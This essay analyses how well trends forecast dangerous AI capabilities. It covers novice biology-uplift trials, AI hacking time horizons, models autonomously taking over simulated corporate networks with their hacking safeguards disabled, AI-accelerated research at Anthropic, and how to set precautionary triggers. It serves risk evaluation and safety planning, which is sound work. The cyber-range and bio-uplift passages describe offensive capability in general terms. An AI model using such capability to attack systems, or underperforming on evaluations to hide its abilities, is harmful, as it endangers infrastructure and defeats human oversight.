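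These objections could shrink the gap considerably, but other evidence suggests that part of it is real. Newsroom America reports that AI models designed evaluations in METR's November tests, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models with the highest scores on its capabilities index.

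Whether the gap delays a danger depends on the attacker's task. Breaking into a computer resembles the tests, because the attacker can easily tell whether it worked. Running a long operation that requires judgement is closer to the work on which models fall short. METR found that horizons for visual computer-use tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. One of its researchers put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Skill with text and code can therefore be a poor guide to how much a model helps with physical work.

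### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Making a biological weapon involves physical work, and nobody can safely rehearse it. Researchers use harmless substitutes to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published laboratory trial.

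The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of experience in the relevant laboratory methods. They gave everyone four hours of training in using AI, then randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and had no safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests).

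The participants then worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks used a harmless virus and together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received objectives without instructions, chose their own materials from an inventory, and could try each task as often as they liked. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

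Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance: completing the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group completed all three (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with effects ranging from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

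"No significant difference" is thus a weak conclusion. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a statistically significant difference. The trial was too small because far fewer people succeeded than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, while experts and superforecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

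*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends an equivalence test for results like this. Researchers decide in advance on the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, then check whether the data exclude effects that large. The trial excludes the paper's example, a fivefold uplift, but not a doubling.

The two standards require very different sample sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a 95% chance of detecting any effect that matters. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, detecting a fivefold uplift with that probability takes about 45 people per group, while detecting a doubling takes about 440. The trial had fewer than 80 people per group.

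Other results from the trial point to a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner on average. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability of some benefit. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis. But it uses much more of the data than the main outcome, which had nine successes.

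The trial is also an imperfect guide to a real attempt. The participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one continuous project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. But a determined attacker might have more experience, more time or specialised biology software. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

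### Test scores, laboratory results and company judgements

The models in the trial had already scored very well on biology tests. One of them, o3, had matched top virologists on a troubleshooting test. Someone who had treated that score as the danger threshold would have expected much more uplift than the trial found.

One explanation Hong and colleagues suggest is that experts write the test questions in technical language, while novices may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. For example, the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Participants who used the models requested materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

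The other explanation is that the participants did not use the models as well as they could have. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. But those who used AI more did not do clearly better at growing cells, which counts against the idea that more use would have been enough. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a demonstration of a laboratory technique is easier to follow than written instructions.

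In September 2026, Anthropic treated a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the company's lower biological threshold, which covers help with known weapons. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgement but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden change.

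The September judgement is consistent with the trial. The models had improved for a year, and even the 2025 results did not rule out a doubling of novices' success. Missing a real danger is also far worse than raising a false alarm, so a company can reasonably act before it has a statistically significant result. But a forecaster can't learn from either judgement what test score corresponds to a given amount of uplift.

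### Predicting uplift from test scores

A trial like this one takes months, and by the time it is published, companies have released better models. Vaccaro and colleagues propose to estimate uplift from test scores instead, using a regression of the form

U = β₀ + β₁ · B₁ + β₂ · B₂ + … + βₙ · Bₙ.

U, the uplift ratio, is people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it. B₁ to Bₙ are a model's scores on n tests. The coefficients β, estimated from past trials, measure how much uplift changes with each score. (Vaccaro and colleagues leave out the constant β₀, but most regressions include one.) The fitted formula would predict a new model's uplift from its scores within days. Researchers would run human trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift was high enough to cause concern.

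The main obstacle is the lack of data. Vaccaro and colleagues found only nine public evaluations of how much AI helps people with harmful tasks, eight of them on biological or chemical weapons. Four of the nine gave no uplift ratio, and the other five are below.

| Evaluation | Participants | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, plans for acquiring a weapon (first study) | Not given | 2.1 |
| Anthropic, plans for acquiring a weapon (second study) | Not given | 2.5 (Opus 4), 1.7 (Sonnet 4), 1.5 (Sonnet 3.7) |
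| Anthropic, reconstructing a virus | Not given | 1.97 (Opus 4.5), 1.82 (Opus 4), 1.32 (Sonnet 3.7) |
| Planning a biological attack | 15 teams | 0.94 |
| OpenAI, research for creating a biological threat | 100 | 1.15 |

According to Vaccaro and colleagues' review, only the 2.1 and 2.5 results were statistically significant. The review lists no significance result for the virus study. Of the nine studies, only OpenAI's had public data.

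The nine ratios come from only about six models, because some models appear more than once. A regression with five test scores and a constant has six coefficients, so it could fit one ratio for each of six models perfectly even if the test scores had nothing to do with uplift. Test scores also tend to rise together across models, so it is hard to tell which of them predicts uplift. An analyst could combine them into a single score, but would still have only about six models.

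Differences between studies also add noise. The first of Anthropic's studies in the table comes from its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the model has three ratios, 2.1, 1.5 and 1.32. This spread is larger than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 in the study that tested both. Anyone who mixed these results in one regression could mistake a change in task or scoring for a change in the models.

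The virus study avoids this problem but has only three models. A straight line fitted to its ratios by release date rises by about 0.07 a month, and at that rate uplift would reach fivefold almost four years after Opus 4.5. But the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from a fall of 0.4 a month to a rise of 0.5, even without counting the errors in the ratios, so the study is almost no help in predicting when uplift would become that large.

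The ratio is also unstable when few people succeed without AI. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, two fewer successes in the internet group would have changed the ratio from 0.79 to 1.3. If nobody in that group had succeeded, the ratio would have been infinite. An infinite ratio could be due to chance in a small trial, though Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as a warning that AI has enabled people to do something they could not do before. The number of completed steps is a better outcome for a regression, because it varies even among people who never finish.

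METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a way to compare models that takes fewer resources. In a pilot, people were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Repeating the comparison for each new generation of models would produce a series of uplift measurements on the same task.

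A similar series in biology would provide the data that the regression needs, though a laboratory task takes much longer than eight hours. The series would also have to include the newest models. A formula fitted to the models of 2025 would have to extrapolate to their successors' higher scores, and could miss a sudden change, such as the arrival of software that lets a model control laboratory equipment. For now, the test scores show that models are getting better at answering biology questions, but they don't measure how many more people could make a weapon with a model's help.

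## Trends in hacking and in automated AI research

Evaluators can test hacking and AI research entirely on computers, so they have more measurements over time for these two dangers than for biological weapons. Forecasting from a trend when a capability will reach a threshold is therefore most likely to work for these two.

### Three records of hacking ability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, estimates how long a human expert would take to complete each of its self-contained hacking exercises. It uses these estimates to calculate 80% time horizons, as METR does for software. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two estimates of how quickly these horizons have doubled. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) instead combines about fifteen hacking tests into one index, using a variant of the method behind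 the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Series | Fitted trend | Newest models against the trend |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Task length doubles every 8 months | Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 well above |
| AISI, February 2026 | Task length doubles every 4.7 months since late 2024 | Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 well above |
| Epoch AI, June 2026 | Index rises in a straight line from early 2025 | Mythos Preview 7 months ahead (90% interval 3–13), GPT-5.5 3 months ahead (1–5) |

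*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* provides a third series by applying METR's method to hacking. It estimates that one open model is 5.7 months behind the best closed models. If that lag is typical, people can download a model with a given level of hacking ability about half a year after closed models reach that level, and no company can then enforce safeguards on the downloaded model.

The change in doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 raises the forecast growth in task lengths from 2.8-fold a year to 5.9-fold. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also gives an eight-month doubling time for some areas, and reports that success on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%.

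AISI fitted its February line to a small number of models, but the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of them was left out. A confidence interval would be wider than that range. The jackknife, a standard method for estimating a standard error from the effects of such omissions, gives a standard error of at least 0.6 months, so a 95% interval would run from about 3.5 to 5.9 months at its narrowest. It would be wider if the models' errors are correlated. Even so, the November estimate of 8 months looks too slow for the period since late 2024. Both estimates can be right if the November one gave more weight to the years before reasoning models.

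AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizons on software tasks over the same period. This supports the hacking figure somewhat, though less than it would if the two organisations had tested different models.

### Off the end of the scale

AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on hacking tasks. Reaching eight hours would take 4.9 doublings, or 23 months at the February pace and 39 months at the November pace. Mythos Preview, released a little over six months after Sonnet 4.5, succeeded on every attempt at AISI's six tasks of eight hours or more.

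Six tasks are too few to determine how far above the line Mythos Preview is. A model that could do only 80% of such tasks would have a 26% chance of being able to do all six, and one that could do 61% would have a 5% chance. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, so the suite can't be used to find the task length at which the model's success rate would begin to fall. AISI has human timings for over a third of the whole suite but only a few for the six longest tasks.

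AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. In its larger network tests it allows up to 100 million tokens, and thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that. The limit keeps the models comparable, but newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. The trend for a well-funded attacker is therefore probably steeper than the published one.

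Epoch AI could measure the lead of Mythos Preview because its index includes newer and harder tests. For tests on which a perfect score is impossible, it had to assume a maximum achievable score. For example, it assumed that a perfect model could exploit 65% of a collection of 898 real software flaws, though any ceiling from 50% upwards gave similar results. The interval for the model's lead, 3 to 13 months, is wide but excludes zero, which would have put the model on the trend line.

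A single model above the trend line is not enough to tell whether progress has sped up. Suppose the old trend put a threshold 24 months away when Mythos Preview came out. If the model was a one-off jump of seven months and progress then continued at the old pace, the threshold is 17 months away. If the pace also doubled after the jump, it is eight and a half months away. GPT-5.5 was also above the trend, but it came out the same spring, and two models released within a few months of each other provide little evidence about the slope.

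The size of the lead also depends on which version of Mythos Preview is plotted. An early checkpoint was about level with GPT-5.5, and the version that Anthropic's partners received in April was far better. According to Epoch AI, some of the people who called the model overhyped were describing the early checkpoint. A chart with one point per model name hides the difference between versions, and a developer can move a trend by several months without releasing anything new.

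The seven-month lead applies to exploiting known flaws. Epoch AI had no test of finding unknown flaws on which models could still improve, so it counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations had recorded. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in usage credits to search for flaws, so the increase reflects both better models and much more searching. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Counts of real-world results avoid the artificiality of tests, but a trend fitted to these counts would partly reflect spending on searches.

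### From a weak network to a hardened one

AISI also builds simulated company networks (cyber ranges) and tests whether a model can take them over without human help. The earliest range below, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended network to which the attacker already has access. The attack has 32 steps and takes a human professional about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the April test in which a model first completed the attack.

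Zero Energy, the hardest so far, has stronger security controls. Its designers modelled likely threats, had the security design reviewed and did not deliberately leave a way in for attackers, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| Network | Model | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, version tested in April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
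| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports the Zero Energy counts and adds that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computation, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

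Small differences in this table could easily be due to chance. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap of three or more successes would still occur about 26% of the time. The difference on Zero Energy is far too large to be due to chance.

Zero Energy was easier than a real attack because no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the safeguards against hacking that an ordinary user would meet, so the results measure what the models can do without them. The extra access weakens the claim that the models could break into a network like this from scratch. It matters less for comparing models, provided that GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access.

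### How a smooth rise can look like a jump

Going from no successes to nothing but successes looks like a sudden leap in ability. It need not be one, because each run on a single network can only pass or fail. Suppose that ability rises at a perfectly steady pace, and that the chance of taking over one particular network is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − m)/w)),

where t is a model's release date, m is the date at which the chance reaches 50%, and w is the time in which the odds of success grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7. If w is one month, 12 runs by models released at different dates would turn out as follows.

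| Release date | Chance of success per run | Expected successes in 12 runs | Chance that all 12 runs end the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months before m | 0.7% | 0.1 | 92% |
| 3 months before m | 5% | 0.6 | 56% |
| 1 month before m | 27% | 3.2 | 2% |
| 1 month after m | 73% | 8.8 | 2% |
| 3 months after m | 95% | 11.4 | 56% |
| 5 months after m | 99.3% | 11.9 | 92% |

Two models released ten months apart, one before m and one after, would have an 85% chance of scoring 0 of 12 and 12 of 12 respectively, even though nothing unusual had happened between them. Only a model released within a month or two of m would show the slope.

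The example depends on a small w. METR's curves for whole suites of tasks are much flatter. With a slope of 0.8, raising the success rate from 5% to 95% takes more than ten doublings of the time horizon, or over three years at the recent pace. But those curves average over tasks with very different obstacles. A single network presents the same obstacles in every run, so once a model can overcome all of them it will usually succeed. The many METR tasks on which a model always passes or always fails also suggest that curves for single tasks are steep.

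The results on Zero Energy set a minimum for the improvement but no maximum. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 attempts, its failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 22%, and 12 successes are compatible with a rate as low as 78%. The odds of success must then have risen at least 12-fold, but a million-fold rise could have produced the same results.

Tests with many separate tasks can show what happened in between. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, and neither model solved any in the top category. In odds, these are increases of about 10-fold, 2.4-fold and 3.1-fold. (GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges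 than on the easy ones, so the labels are a rough guide to what a model finds difficult.)

On another of Irregular's tests, which requires carrying out an attack from start to finish, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 27% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 59%. Earlier in the year, Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 16.6%, Mythos Preview 29.2% and its successor Mythos 5 36.7%. Before them, Gemini 3 Pro had scored zero. The scores rose quickly but passed through intermediate values, which fits fast, fairly smooth improvement better than a sudden jump between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

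The same contrast appears within The Last Ones. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in April, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The share of attempts that ended in a complete takeover rose from zero to three in ten, while the average share of steps completed, which gives more warning, rose from half to about two thirds.

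Partial scores are also an imperfect guide to ability because, as Lewis argues, their units are not equal in size. If the last ten steps of an attack are much harder than the first 22, a model that reaches step 22 may still be far from being able to complete the attack.

### One network and a written threshold

Extrapolating even a well-measured trend gives a date only if there is a threshold to reach, and the thresholds for hacking are defined in words rather than numbers. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level if it can find and exploit, without human help, unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Before the release of Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level, and it has since rated both Astra models Critical.

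Zero Energy bears mostly on the second condition. The 23 successful runs leave little doubt that the Astra models can take over Zero Energy, but they are much weaker evidence about other networks, because the sample contains only one network. If the models could break into only 5% of comparable networks, AISI would still have had a 5% chance of building one of those. Statistically, then, the test excludes only very low success rates across such networks. The reviewed design and the models' discovery of routes nobody had planted make a higher rate plausible.

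Irregular's results are closer to the first condition, since they involve real systems. GPT-6 Astra scored 39% on the hard challenges and solved none in the top category, so by this measure it falls short of exploiting everything. OpenAI can still reasonably treat the model as Critical, because meeting one condition is enough and wrongly rating the model below Critical could be very harmful.

But a forecaster in April 2026 could not have worked out when AI would reach "Critical". AISI says that its evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold or how test results translate to defended systems. AISI had a doubling time for task lengths, but nobody knew which length corresponded to "Critical". By the time the test results were strong enough to suggest the answer, models had completed nearly everything in AISI's suite.

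### METR's assessment of Anthropic

For automated AI research, by contrast, one company has set a numerical threshold, but outsiders cannot see most of the data. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks assessing how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal records of test scores, training computation, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures.

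METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks at around double their pace between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

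Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, or 13 to 35 months of earlier progress in a year. The uncertainty is therefore greater than the statistical interval shows, especially at the low end. Including other developers' models lowered the ratio to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier models were better than their recorded scores, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its competitors do.

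The ratio also depends on the baseline, which runs from March 2024 to October 2025. That period nearly coincides with a faster phase in the general Epoch index. Ho and colleagues found that this phase began around April 2024 and was almost twice as fast as the years before. If both ratios are right and apply to the same scale, Anthropic's recent pace is nearly four times the pace before 2024. Comparing it with the whole record since 2019 would give a much larger ratio from the same scores.

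METR also guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this guess substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration.

Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which follows from these figures. If the total speed-up is 2 and AI contributes 80% of it on a logarithmic scale, AI's part is 2^0.8, or 1.74. With the same 80% share, a total of 1.3 would make AI's part 1.2, and a total of 3 would make it 2.4.

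Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a twofold acceleration. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its work, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

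A quantitative threshold is better than a vague one, but measurements this imprecise cannot show whether the true figure is above or below 2, because the error is several times the distance between the estimate and the threshold. If the upper half of METR's later interval, from 1.9 to 2.8, follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40% chance that the index was rising at least twice as fast as before. In November Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on expected rather than observed progress.

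METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Nobody outside METR and Anthropic can reanalyse it, whereas Besiroglu and colleagues found the error in the Chinchilla scaling law because they could read the data off a published chart. METR took no payment for the work, which makes deliberate bias less likely but does not prevent honest mistakes.

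### A steady index and tasks that need judgement

Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to an October 2026 article in Decrypt. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computation and greater investment. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said AI's help in building later models was a major factor in recent gains.

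The two companies' findings need not conflict, because the companies may use AI differently and their indexes may contain different tests. A steady index is also weak evidence against a recent speed-up if few new models enter it each year. In the earlier example of eight models over two years, the last four alone would have been too few to distinguish no growth from growth at twice the fitted pace. METR's figure of 1.4, which includes all developers' models, is compatible with a large acceleration at Anthropic and a small one elsewhere.

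Gemini 4 Argon is also an example of how hard it is to tell from a score alone why it is above a trend, since more computation, better staff and help from AI would each raise the score. METR's case for crediting AI depends on ruling out computation and on internal evidence about how people work. The redactions affect this part of the case most.

Both indexes mostly measure tasks whose answers are easy to check. Epoch AI found evidence of acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can use programs to check results and reward models automatically during training. It warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

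The November update by Kinniment and colleagues includes tasks meant to test this. Newsroom America reports that models failed to design useful evaluations and graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the tasks but was not surprised by the results. Because the tasks are few and new, the results show a weakness in late 2026 but not yet whether it is shrinking.

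AI could have this weakness and still have sped up research a lot so far. Suppose that AI doubles the speed of four fifths of research work but doesn't help with the last fifth, which is judgement. The research then takes 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 0.6 of the original time, a speed-up of 1.7. If AI instead did the four fifths at ten times the original speed, the total speed-up would be 3.6, and even infinite speed would raise it only to 5. If AI remains unable to help with judgement, this will limit future acceleration much more than it has so far. METR nevertheless found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives this finding much weight and writes that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away.

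### When AI speeds up its own development

If AI has begun to drive its own progress, trend forecasts lose part of their foundation. A fitted slope describes how fast capability rose when people did nearly all the research, with a certain growth in money and computation. Once AI contributes, the pace depends on the capability already reached:

rate of progress = v · s(C),

where v is the pace without AI's help, C is current capability and s is the speed-up that AI of that capability provides. For most of the record s was close to 1, so the old data help to estimate v but contain almost no information about how s grows with C. More data from those years would narrow the confidence interval around a number that no longer determines the outcome.

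Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on whether better AI speeds up research more than the research gets harder. Suppose each step in capability takes d times as much research as the one before, because the easier ideas are used up, while the better AI makes research u times as fast. With staff and computing fixed, each step then takes d/u times as long as the last. If d is 1.2 and u is 1.3, each step takes about 8% less time than the previous one, and progress keeps accelerating. If the values are swapped, each step takes about 8% more time, and progress slows even though AI helps more with every step. These are nearly the accelerating and slowing paths that differed by more than three years at the tenth doubling.

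Measuring the speed-up directly avoids some of this difficulty, but only two rough values exist. Besides the 1.7 for November 2026, Lifland and colleagues considered a speed-up of 1.2 in May. The table extends those two values in four ways and shows the resulting progress from November onward, measured by how many months it would take without AI's help.

| Assumption about the speed-up | Speed-up after one year | Progress in one year | Progress in two years |
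|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1.7 | 1.7 | 20 months | 41 months |
| Rises by 0.5 every six months | 2.7 | 26 months | 65 months |
| Grows 1.42-fold every six months | 3.4 | 29 months | 89 months |
| The part above 1 grows 3.5-fold every six months | 9.6 | 50 months | About 520 months |

All four rules fit both values exactly, but their predictions differ by a factor of 2.4 after one year and about 13 after two. The last rule soon gives absurd results, so it would have to stop holding at some point, perhaps because of a shortage of computation for experiments. Neither the two values of s nor the trend in test scores can show when that would happen.

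Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027 when they extrapolate research skill in a straight line, with no further acceleration from AI. Their full model, which includes that acceleration, gives February 2027. The full model also uses a higher estimate of present research skill, so the acceleration accounts for only part of the five-to-seven-month difference. Its share would grow over longer periods.

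Hacking forecasts have the same problem, because companies use their automated research to build the models that AISI tests. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a hacking level two doublings away is 9.4 months off. If AI also doubles the pace of progress in hacking, that level is only 4.7 months off, and no one could have predicted the change from the hacking data collected so far.

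## How forecast error should set a precautionary trigger

Forecasts of dangerous capabilities will keep being wrong, sometimes by a year or more, but developers and governments still have to decide when to start work on safeguards. They can decide in advance by setting a trigger, a measured or forecast capability level at which they must act. How far below the capability threshold to set the trigger depends on how large the forecast errors are and on whether it does more harm to forecast a capability too early or too late.

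### Starting early or being caught unprepared

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to start building safeguards now. Starting costs C, whether or not the safeguards turn out to be needed so soon. Waiting costs nothing if no model crosses the threshold before safeguards are ready, and L if one does. If p is the probability of such a crossing, waiting costs pL on average, so the developer should start when

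p > C/L.

This is the cost-loss rule from weather forecasting, which *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, traces to work published in 1952. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies the rule to checking answers that may be faulty. If an answer has a 30% chance of a fault, reviewing it is worthwhile when the review costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not when it costs 40%.

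If C/L is 1/20, the developer should start preparing safeguards once the chance of being caught unprepared exceeds 5%. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) shows that comparing a probability with C/L is equivalent to using the matching percentile of the forecast, so the same rule works with dates. The developer should start when the 5th percentile of the crossing date, rather than the median, falls within the time needed to get safeguards ready.

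Planning by the 5th percentile of the forecast crossing date instead of the median can mean starting work on safeguards much earlier. In the earlier example of eight models with a four-month doubling time, the fitted line reaches a 64-fold longer time horizon after 24 months, and the 5th percentile of that crossing date is about 17 months. If safeguards take nine months, a developer planning by the median would start in 15 months, and one planning by the 5th percentile would start in about eight.

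The rule assumes that the probabilities are calibrated. If crossings that forecasters call 5% likely happen 15% of the time, the developer accepts three times the intended risk. It also assumes that safeguards prevent the whole loss. If they prevent only half of it, the developer should start at 10% instead of 5%. Finally, it assumes that starting now makes a difference. If the crossing will come before safeguards started today would be ready, the developer has to slow down as well.

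C is often smaller than it seems. If a developer will eventually need the safeguards, waiting saves only the cost of having them early, such as months of extra security staff or delayed products. L depends on whose losses count. If C/L is 1/20 for society but the company would bear only a tenth of the loss, the company's own ratio is 1/2, so it would wait until a crossing was as likely as not.

### Turning the probability into a safety margin

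A trigger is easier to enforce if it is a test score instead of a probability. The safety margin is the distance between that score and the capability threshold. It has to cover growth during the lead time, which is the longest gap between tests plus the time needed to build safeguards, and it needs an allowance for measurement error. For a quantity that grows exponentially,

trigger = threshold / (e · 2^(d/T)),

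where d is the lead time, T is the doubling time and e is the factor by which the true level might exceed the measured one.

This example uses a threshold of 160 hours, about one working month, only as an illustration. If the developer tests every three months and needs six months to build safeguards, the lead time is nine months. The table's allowance for error is a factor of 2.

| Doubling time | Growth in nine months | Trigger |
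|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 5.7-fold | 14 hours |
| 4 months | 4.8-fold | 17 hours |
| 7 months | 2.4-fold | 33 hours |

By the earlier rough extrapolation, frontier horizons will be between 60 and 100 hours at the end of 2026. If 160 hours were the right threshold, they would by then have passed all three triggers. METR considers measurements with its 1.1 tasks unreliable at 16 hours, and the 33-hour trigger is well above that. A developer that could not measure longer horizons would have to lower the trigger or add longer tasks.

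The factor e should come from the same percentile as the rest of the decision. At a ratio of 1/20, it should be large enough to cover 95% of errors, as estimated from a prediction interval or from past misses. If the errors, measured in doublings, follow a bell curve and a factor of 2 covers 95% of them, other ratios give these triggers at a four-month doubling time:

| C/L | Allowance for error | Trigger |
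|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 1.4-fold | 24 hours |
| 1/20 | 2-fold | 17 hours |
| 1/100 | 2.7-fold | 13 hours |
| 1/500 | 3.4-fold | 10 hours |

A hundredfold change in the ratio moves the trigger by a factor of 2.4, or about five months of progress. If very large errors are more common than a bell curve implies, the triggers in the lower rows should be even lower.

Over nine months, statistical error in the doubling time adds little to the forecast error. In the eight-model example, it contributes about 0.4 doublings at the 95th percentile. If it is independent of the measurement error, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 1.07 doublings, compared with 1 for measurement error alone. This lowers the trigger only from 17 hours to 16. Using a seven-month doubling time when the true one is four months has a much larger effect.

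The time needed to build safeguards may be the least certain part of the formula. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models research to prevent humans from losing control of AI. In its scenario, the most capable model's monthly risk of catastrophe would be about 57 times the permitted level without safeguards. Reducing the risk to that level takes at least 17.2 months if all computation goes into safety research. If the research is 57% as productive as assumed, it takes about 30 months.

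With a four-month doubling time and a factor of 2 for error, a lead time of 17.2 months would put the trigger at 4 hours, and one of 30 months would put it at less than half an hour. Gan takes the inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and the problem is probably harder than building safeguards against hacking. But the calculation shows that a developer could measure capabilities well and still start far too late because it misjudged how long its safety work would take.

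### How testing affects the warning

The formula treats measurement error as equally likely to raise or lower a score, but tests of dangerous capabilities are more likely to miss an ability than to detect one that the system lacks. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), these tests can show what a system can do but cannot establish an upper limit on its abilities, since a system that fails a test might have passed if the evaluators had prompted it differently.

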